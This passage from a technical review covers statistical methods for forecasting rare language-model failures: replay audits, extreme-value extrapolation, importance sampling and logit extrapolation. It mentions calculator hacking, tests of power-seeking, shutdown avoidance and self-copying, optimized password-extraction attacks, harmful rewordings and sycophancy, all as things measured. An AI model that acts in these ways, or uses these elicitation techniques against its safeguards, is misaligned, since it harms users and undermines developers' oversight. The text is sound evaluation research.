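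One explanation is that models with fewer everyday failures also have fewer serious ones. Another is that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect everyday failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll do not determine which is correct. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

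### New and rare failures

The audit for unknown kinds of misbehavior has had one success. Williams and colleagues found, after GPT-5.1's release, that auditing its replays beforehand would have revealed calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in these ChatGPT conversations. Because the test was retrospective and the behavior was relatively common, this is limited evidence that the audit would catch other kinds of misbehavior.

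The researchers had predicted that no new misalignment in GPT-5.4 would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten unknown behaviors, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit of real conversations found no new misalignment, which fits the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behavior that occurs at least ten times.

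OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a replay of 200,000 conversations would rule out only rates above about one in 67,000.

Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, but slowly. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven selection. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use it.

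## Extrapolating from the worst tested prompts

A replay of 200,000 conversations is too small to measure failures that occur once in ten million. But a test can provide information about such failures even if every answer is harmless, because some prompts are more likely to cause a failure than others. A model might refuse two requests but have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on the first and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the second. Jones and colleagues use the tested prompts most likely to cause a failure to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment.

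### The largest values in a sample

Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Its main theorem is similar to the central limit theorem, but applies to the largest value instead of the average. If the distribution of the largest value, after shifting and rescaling, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape must belong to one of three families. The table gives an example of each family, with the values that one draw in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million exceed.

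| Family | Chance of exceeding x | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | e^(−x) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Fréchet | 1/x² | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weibull | 1 − x, for x from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

In the Gumbel example, drawing a hundred times more values always adds 4.6 to the largest value to expect. In the Fréchet example it multiplies that largest value by ten, and in the Weibull example the largest value approaches a ceiling. Someone who knows the family and has measured the first column can estimate the other columns without drawing a million values.

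### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues first estimate the per-prompt failure probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A riskier prompt has a higher score. For example, p = 10^-6 gives −2.63 and p = 0.5 gives 0.37. The two logarithms spread out tiny probabilities and keep every forecast probability below one, however high the score.

The next step is to rank the m test prompts by score and estimate how rare each of the top ones is. The highest score gets a *survival* of 1/(m + 1), meaning that about that share of all prompts would score higher. The second gets 2/(m + 1), and so on. A straight line through the ten highest scores then relates survival S to the score:

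ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of n prompts, Jones and colleagues set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). For large x, this is nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), so its logarithm falls in a straight line as x rises.

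Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel family by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Picking the most dangerous of n prompts is also a kind of optimization, so the logarithm of −ln p might fall roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. The analogy is a reason to try a linear fit, but measurements are needed to show whether it holds.

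Suppose, using two points instead of ten, that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. Between these points, −ln p shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line means assuming that −ln p shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Score ψ | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
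|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The probability rises a hundredfold in the first step but only about fourfold in the last. If it kept rising a hundredfold with each step, it would reach 1 at 100,000 prompts and 100 at a million, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

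Small errors in the measurements can change the forecast severalfold. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a failure probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million prompts would be about 0.012 instead of 0.065.

### Three measures of risk

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest per-prompt failure probability among n prompts, as in the table. It matters most if users can find and share the most effective prompt.

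The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 would fail at least 1% of the time, and one in 2.4 billion at least half the time.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. If the line in the example holds, a million prompts would produce 1.3 failures on average and about a 74% chance of at least one, even though the worst prompt would cause a failure only 6.5% of the time.

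### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw the information out. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which are text predictors that had not yet been trained as assistants.

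Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities for so many prompts would have taken too much computation, so most of the outcomes were proxies. For worst-query and aggregate risk, a failure was one fixed sentence that gives away a key fact. The probability of that sentence can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, but it excludes every other way of stating the same fact. For behavior frequency, the proxy was the probability of the most informative word in the sentence, given the words before it. An attacker could exploit this probability only by writing the beginning of the model's answer.

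A second group of tests concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option, which may differ from how often a model would take such actions when it can act freely.

The table compares the line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal fit). Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

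| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For dangerous information, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

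The line's advantage over the log-normal fit depended on the size of the test. With 100 test prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the line did no better. With 1,000 test prompts and the same deployment, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.0 for the log-normal fit. The choice of test prompts also added error. Averaging the forecasts of behavior frequency from many random test sets halved the error, but a developer usually has only one test set.

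The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a perfect line would underestimate it about 63% of the time, rather than the half that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method. This is because the line predicts the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the worst of n random prompts exceeds that level with probability 1 − 1/e. So 34% reflects a considerable tendency to overestimate.

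The most realistic test used sampled answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, or 500 times when failures were scarce. An answer counted as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere, which is still a proxy because an answer can contain the word without being useful. Forecasts for 1,000 to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the highest probability seen in the test was used as the forecast. When the worst prompt failed less than half the time in the test but more than half the time in deployment, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

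That experiment covered only prompts that fail fairly often. A hundred answers cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million, and a prompt with no observed failures has no usable score. Estimating small probabilities with less compute would help. Angell and colleagues used such estimates on 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk of the worst prompts in the other 70%.

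None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, because billions are only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold increases, and their tests of worst-query risk from 1,000 prompts covered at most two. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source and gave no error bars for their forecasts.

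### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why the line misses. The error in the forecast of the highest score has three main parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt

The noise comes from chance differences in which prompts appear in the test and in deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how fast the model's scores rise toward the tail. With ten scores, the noise pushes forecasts upward on average. One reason is that the method underestimates how rare the highest-scoring prompts are. It treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 case, but on a logarithmic scale such a prompt is on average about a one-in-1,800 case. This makes the line too steep.

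If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts. This bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further, which fits a pattern that Jones and colleagues had noticed in their own overestimates. An earlier version of the analysis, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes overestimation as safer than underestimation. Schwarzer and Niekum have since derived corrections that remove the average bias but not the random variation.

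Curvature is the error that arises when the tail is not straight. The bell curve belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail bends. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through these two points predicts 5.38 for one in a million, which is higher than the true value of 4.75. If the tail is heavier than the straight line, the forecast is too low.

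A tester can estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it, but an estimate from a few thousand prompts can mislead. The tail index describes this shape. It is zero for the Gumbel family, positive for heavy tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how reliable estimates of the index are for toxic language. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect had been due to chance. A standard check of how well the fitted curve matched the data had not revealed the problem.

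The scale of the scores also matters. Zhou's toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and for four models they gave indices between 0.9 and 1.2. Indices that high would mean very heavy tails, which a score capped at 1 cannot have. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and looked further out in the tail, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou uses a formula in which the standard error of the index is about (1 + index)/√k for k values in the tail. For ten values and an index near zero, this is 0.3, which is too large to tell the three families apart. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the family in advance, so they cannot use the data to detect a wrong choice.

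The third part of the error arises when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test happened to miss. The line then fits only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low. Fitting a better curve would not help if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

### Eleven models on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 English prompts from WildChat that are labeled toxic in the dataset. They used six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a failure if it began with a word from a list of offensive words, so this measure was also a proxy, and a mild one.

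The typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for each of the eleven models at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual worst-query risk ranged from 5 times the forecast, for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, to 246 times, for the Gemma model with 27 billion. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict, however.

Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found overestimates. One likely reason for the difference is that their prompts for each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions, while WildChat users ask for very different things. The small test may also have contributed. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, with a similar list of words and a broader set of flagged prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as were tested were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high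 with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin in one direction.

### Training a model to be predictable

The shape of the tail depends on the model as well as on the prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the forecasting method works on it, rather than changing the method.

Each training step randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It then fits the line to the test set, compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared differences. Using a new split at each step prevents the model from fitting one particular split.

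The main experiment was a password game. The system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and told the model never to reveal it, and each user prompt was an attempt to extract it. A prompt's failure probability was the chance that the model's first token was the password. About 0.3% of the prompts contained strings that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually included none of these prompts, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one.

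On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast went from being off by a factor of 57 to being off by a factor of 1.8. Correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did training the model directly to leak less.

The gain was less clear in a second experiment, in which a program crosses a grid and must avoid traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction of the forecasts, which brought the reduction to a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

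### Safeguards against a riskier model

A forecast that is too low becomes more accurate if the test prompts become more dangerous. Training had this effect in an early version of the password game. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum added an "improving-only mask", which blocks any part of an update that would reduce the forecast error by raising a prompt's risk. The mask is not fully effective, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that lowers the risk of one prompt can raise the risk of another. A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to the original.

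With the mask, the highest leak probability in the password game fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct training against leaks. A gentler version is available for developers who want to change the model as little as possible. It lets a risk that has fallen rise back toward its original level but penalizes going above it, and it limits how much training can compress the tail. On toxic WildChat prompts, this version reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts not used in training.

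Even here, some individual prompts became riskier. Each of the 40 groups contained at least one, and the largest increase was about tenfold.

### A safer model or only a better forecast?

Training can reduce the forecast error by straightening the tail or by squeezing all the risks closer together, which leaves less room for error. To separate these effects, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled each trained tail to roughly the spread it would have had without the squeezing, then measured the error again. In a harder version of the password game, training with the mask had reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After the adjustment, the error was about five times larger than the original model's, so by this measure the whole gain came from squeezing. The gentler training had reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4. After the adjustment, the reduction was still a factor of 3.5, so most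 of the gain came from straightening the tail.

Training with the mask therefore mainly makes the measured risks much lower, which direct safety training can also do, while the gentler training mainly makes them easier to forecast. The gentler training also made the model somewhat safer by the same score, lowering the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average.

A lower score may not mean a safer model, because a model could learn to avoid the password in its first token and reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 answers, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it, and neither did the one trained directly against leaks. Even if all 8,064 answers were independent, the rule of three would rule out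 only leak rates above about 0.04%.

An earlier attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts shows that a score can improve while a model becomes unusable. The forecast improved in all 12 training runs, and at every model size the measured probability of an offensive first word fell by an average of at least 47 orders of magnitude. But the penalty meant to preserve normal behavior had acted on the wrong token. When the researchers tested trained models of three sizes on ordinary requests, none gave a usable reply, and most replies were strings of asterisks.

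An accurate forecast is valuable even if the model is no safer, because a developer who learns that the worst-query risk will be high can delay the release. But the training needs deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it can correct the forecast only for kinds of prompt the developer already has. In one experiment, the test sets contained only the mildest attacks and the deployments contained only the other kinds. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of 59, because the training data had the same mismatch. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test a kind of attack that was missing from the training data.

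## Making rare failures common and reweighting them

Forecasts from the worst tested prompts start with each prompt's failure probability, and measuring a small probability by counting failures takes many samples. *Importance sampling* can estimate it from far fewer. The tester samples from a *proposal model*, a version of the model altered to fail often, and then corrects mathematically for the alteration.

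### How reweighting works

Let P(answer) be the probability that the tested model gives a particular answer to a prompt, and Q(answer) the probability that the proposal model gives it. A tester who has both models can compute these by running each one on the text and multiplying the token probabilities. The per-prompt failure probability is the sum of P(answer) over all failing answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(answer) leaves the sum unchanged:

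failure probability = sum over failing answers of Q(answer) × [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

Each failure counts as its *weight*, P(answer)/Q(answer), and each harmless answer counts as zero. The tester estimates the failure rate by drawing k answers from the proposal model, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by k.

Suppose a model fails on some prompt with probability 0.001 and can fail in two ways, A and B. The table compares two proposal models.

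| Answer | Tested model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Failure B | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 8 |
| Harmless | 0.999 | 0.5 | – | 0.4999 | – |

Half of the good proposal's answers are failures, each with a weight of 0.002, so the average is 0.001, which matches the true failure rate. A hundred draws give a standard error of 10% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws for the same precision.

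An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single draw would reveal it. But building this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, so testers try to approximate the ideal proposal.

### When the proposal neglects a way of failing

The poor proposal also fails half the time, and its estimate is still right on average: 0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.0001 × 8 = 0.001. But 1,000 draws have a 90% chance of containing no failure of type B. In that case the tester sees about 500 failures of type A, all with the same weight, and estimates 0.0002 with a standard error of only 3%. That estimate looks precise but is only a fifth of the true rate. If one failure of type B appears, it adds 0.008, and the estimate is about eight times too high.

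Reweighting is unbiased only if the proposal distribution gives some probability to every failure the tested model can produce. If it gives any of these failures zero probability, the estimate will be too low on average, and drawing more samples will not help.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal:

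(standard error / failure probability)² = [(1 − s) + D] / (s × N)

Here N is the number of draws and s is the share of the proposal's answers that are failures. D measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the tested model's. It is 0 for the good proposal and about 3,200 for the poor one. By this formula, the poor proposal needs over six times as many draws as plain sampling to reach the same standard error, even though half its answers are failures.

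A tester can't rule out this problem by inspecting the weights. The failures with the largest weights are the ones the proposal gives too little probability, so they are the least likely to appear in the test.

### Why long answers cause trouble

An answer's weight is calculated by dividing the tested model's probability for each token by the proposal's, then multiplying these ratios together, so small differences build up. Suppose that at every step the tested model gives two words a 50% probability each, while the proposal gives them 60% and 40%. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25, even if the words have nothing to do with the failure. After 10 steps, it takes about 1.5 of these unevenly weighted draws to provide as much information as one draw with equal weights. After 100 steps it takes about 59, and after 500 steps about 700 million.

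Angell and colleagues use two remedies. In the first, the proposal generates only the beginning of an answer and the tested model generates the rest, so all later factors equal one. They can also blend the proposal's token probabilities with the tested model's, which keeps every answer possible. If the tested model makes up 10% of the blend, no single factor can exceed 10, but the product of many factors still can.

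### Harmful answers from open models

The repeated-sampling experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests used 3.13 million answers from each model. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 16.6% to 99.5%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, but beyond that it gave harmful answers to more of the requests.

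To reduce the work this requires, Angell and colleagues made proposal models by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it generates text. They steered at different strengths and used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength likely to give the smallest error. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the tested model and makes the weights less even.

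With the chosen proposals, 1,000 samples per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Choosing a proposal takes extra samples, but the same proposal works for all the requests.

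The plain samples are only a rough standard of comparison. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison excluded requests with no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000.

The method also worked for misbehavior in response to harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 to test for invented facts. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. For both models they tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

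All of these tests used a single question and models that do not write out reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models, but the weight would then include a factor for every token of the reasoning, and there could be thousands. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

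### The same request in other words

Estimates that take less compute make it practical to test many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, with no attempt to get around the tested model's training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two requests picked at random.

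| Request | Tested model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The smallest estimates are the least certain. Checking a probability of 5 × 10^-12 by counting would take trillions of samples, and the estimate could be far too low if the steered model rarely or never produced some type of failure. The highest of 25 estimates is also likely to be somewhat too high, because it may rank first partly by chance.

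However, plain sampling confirmed the effect. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Forecasts for unseen prompts therefore need estimates for many wordings.

### Rare errors across many inputs

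Researchers can also use importance sampling to search for inputs that cause failures, as Wu and Hilton did with small transformers. Kim, Gu and colleagues applied it to school mathematics in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one error in 100,000. They wrote nine problem templates with replaceable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. They estimated how often a model gets a random version wrong when it answers several times and the majority answer is used.

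The errors were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the sugar-to-water ratio included one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues start by drawing every name and number equally often. After each round of tests, they raise the probability of the values that appeared in wrong answers. They mix 10% to 50% of the original distribution into the final proposal. At 10%, no weight can exceed 10. This limit is much more useful here than for long answers, because each problem has a single weight rather than one factor per token.

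For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many answered problems as this method to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. On the other templates and models, the reduction was at most about 17-fold and often less than threefold. The large reduction depended on taking the majority of 16 answers. With a majority of four, it almost disappeared, because more of the errors were random slips that could happen on any version. The method should therefore help less with ordinary use, where a model answers once.

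The results show differences between models that ordinary test scores hide. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.025%. Both rates are well above the one error in 100,000 that the five-nines standard allows. When a model made no errors in a million samples, the upper bound on its error rate was 0.0005%, which meets the standard.

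### Training a proposal model

Testing an estimator on much rarer events requires events whose true probabilities are known. Yang and colleagues mostly used events in which a chosen token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens that a model writes. For each ordinary run, they add up the probabilities that the model gave this token at each step, stopping once it appears. The average of these sums estimates the event's probability, even if the token never appears in any run. For the rarest events, the relative standard error of this reference value was 1.3% or less. Counting how often the token appears would take about 10^11 runs to reach a relative standard error of even 10% for a probability of 10^-9.

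Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model as the proposal. In each of 300 rounds, the copy generates 128 texts, and training then adjusts the copy's weights to increase a search signal, such as the average log-probability of the chosen token, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even enough. After training, the tester draws new texts from the copy and reweights them.

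Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The table shows how many samples were needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figures in the last column include training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Reweighted samples | Total saving in computation |
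|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (average of ten events) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949x |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35x |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11x |
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017x |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the new method reduced computation more than 800-fold at each of the three text lengths, even for stricter accuracy targets. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. In the last row, the new method took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. For the three-word events, the two methods took the same amount of computation at probabilities between about one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

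An event's probability is harder to estimate when the event can happen in more ways. For example, three words can appear in six different orders, and if any order counts, the proposal distribution has to cover all six. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many reweighted samples as GPT-2 Small for single tokens of similar rarity, which suggests that larger models may need more samples.

These events are much simpler than most failures that matter for safety. A token's probability is an obvious signal when searching for outputs that contain it, but a signal for deception is harder to define. Yang and colleagues argue that the signal can be broader than the failure. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could reward any attempt at deletion. Attempts made without the permissions would waste samples but would not bias the estimate.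 A signal that favored only some ways of deleting data would be more dangerous, because the proposal could neglect the others.

### Extending a trend instead of reweighting

*Logit path extrapolation*, another method from 2026, avoids weights altogether. It needs a less safe version of the tested model, such as one with weaker safety training. At every token, it blends the scores (logits) that the two models give to each possible next token:

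blended score = a × tested model's score + (1 − a) × less safe model's score

The tester measures the failure rate at several values of a where failures are common. The logarithm of the rate often falls along a nearly straight line as a increases, so the tester extends the line to a = 1, where only the tested model is left. For example, if the rate is 10% at a = 0.4 and 1% at a = 0.6, the line gives 0.1% at a = 0.8 and 0.01% for the tested model.

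On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, this method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. The task was to identify which prompts would cause a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 runs, among those that had caused none in 100. That requires ranking prompts correctly, which is easier than estimating their failure probabilities. The method also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

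The line is not guaranteed to stay straight. Blending changes the relative odds of any two tokens at a steady exponential rate, but the probability of a failure is usually a sum over many answers, whose probabilities can change at different rates.

The most serious objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose a coding model can leak a password by showing it in an error message or by writing it to a log file. The less safe model nearly always leaks it through the error message. The tested model does this once in two million runs but writes the password to the log once in 50,000. A tester who extrapolates from blends of the two models sees almost only error-message leaks and predicts a rate of one in two million, which is about 40 times too low. Reweighting answers from the less safe model would usually miss the log-file leaks too.

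### A test on fine-tuned models

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares extrapolation and reweighting on the same samples. Both methods are used to estimate how often Qwen3-8B still writes insecure code after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) meant to prevent it. In one task, the model must write code that always takes the same time to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

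The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token scores, and goes beyond the original model until failures are common. It chooses how far to go by measuring how much the token probabilities change, so no judge is needed at this stage. A judge then labels 1,024 answers from one amplified version. Their failures provide both the rate at that point and the slope of the trend:

slope of ln(failure rate) = average over sampled failures of the slope of ln(probability of that answer)

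Both slopes describe change as the amplification gets stronger. One amplified version is enough to draw the line because each failing answer's response to amplification can be calculated from the token probabilities. With the same number of labels, estimates from one version were typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four versions.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked their estimates against direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest below one in 10,000. Extrapolation came within a factor of three of the counted rate for 37 of them. For short expressions, where failures take a single form, reweighting the same answers was about as accurate as extrapolation. Reweighting with a more carefully chosen proposal was the most accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19, but required about four times as many labels.

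The results differed for whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 cases, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The step number shows how long the fine-tuning had run.

| Task | Directly counted rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Coverage |
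|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, step 10 | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 502, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 502, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 329, step 7 | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 400, step 10 | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Reweighting was more accurate when coverage was high, but could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 80 in either direction when coverage was low. The overestimate in the second row came from one rare failure with a very large weight, like failure B under the poor proposal. A tester can't use coverage as a warning, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

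Task 502 shows how the failures can differ. The program must convert a file without running any malicious code hidden in it. Fine-tuning taught the model to read the file with a safe function. In the direct counts at steps 8 and 9, every failing program used the safe function but did not handle the error that a malicious file causes. Reversing the fine-tuning would mainly bring back the unsafe function, which is a different failure. Whether these cases count as failures also depends on how strict the judge is, because the programs failed the security test without running malicious code.

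Amplifying too strongly can make reweighting less accurate without visible signs. In a separate experiment with 35 failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the proposal further from the fine-tuned model. The typical error stayed at 1.33x, but one estimate became 283 times too low. With slightly weaker amplification, a single sequence had supplied 99.1% of that estimate, but the stronger amplification never produced that sequence in 1,024 draws.

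Extrapolation is also sensitive to the starting point. When Reichherzer and colleagues measured one step closer to the region where nearly every answer fails, only 6 of the 35 extrapolated estimates came within a factor of three of the true rate. They suggest checking extrapolation against reweighting, since the two methods rely on different assumptions. A large disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. For task 502 at step 9, the two estimates were within a factor of three of each other, yet extrapolation was 8 times too low and reweighting was 24 times too low.

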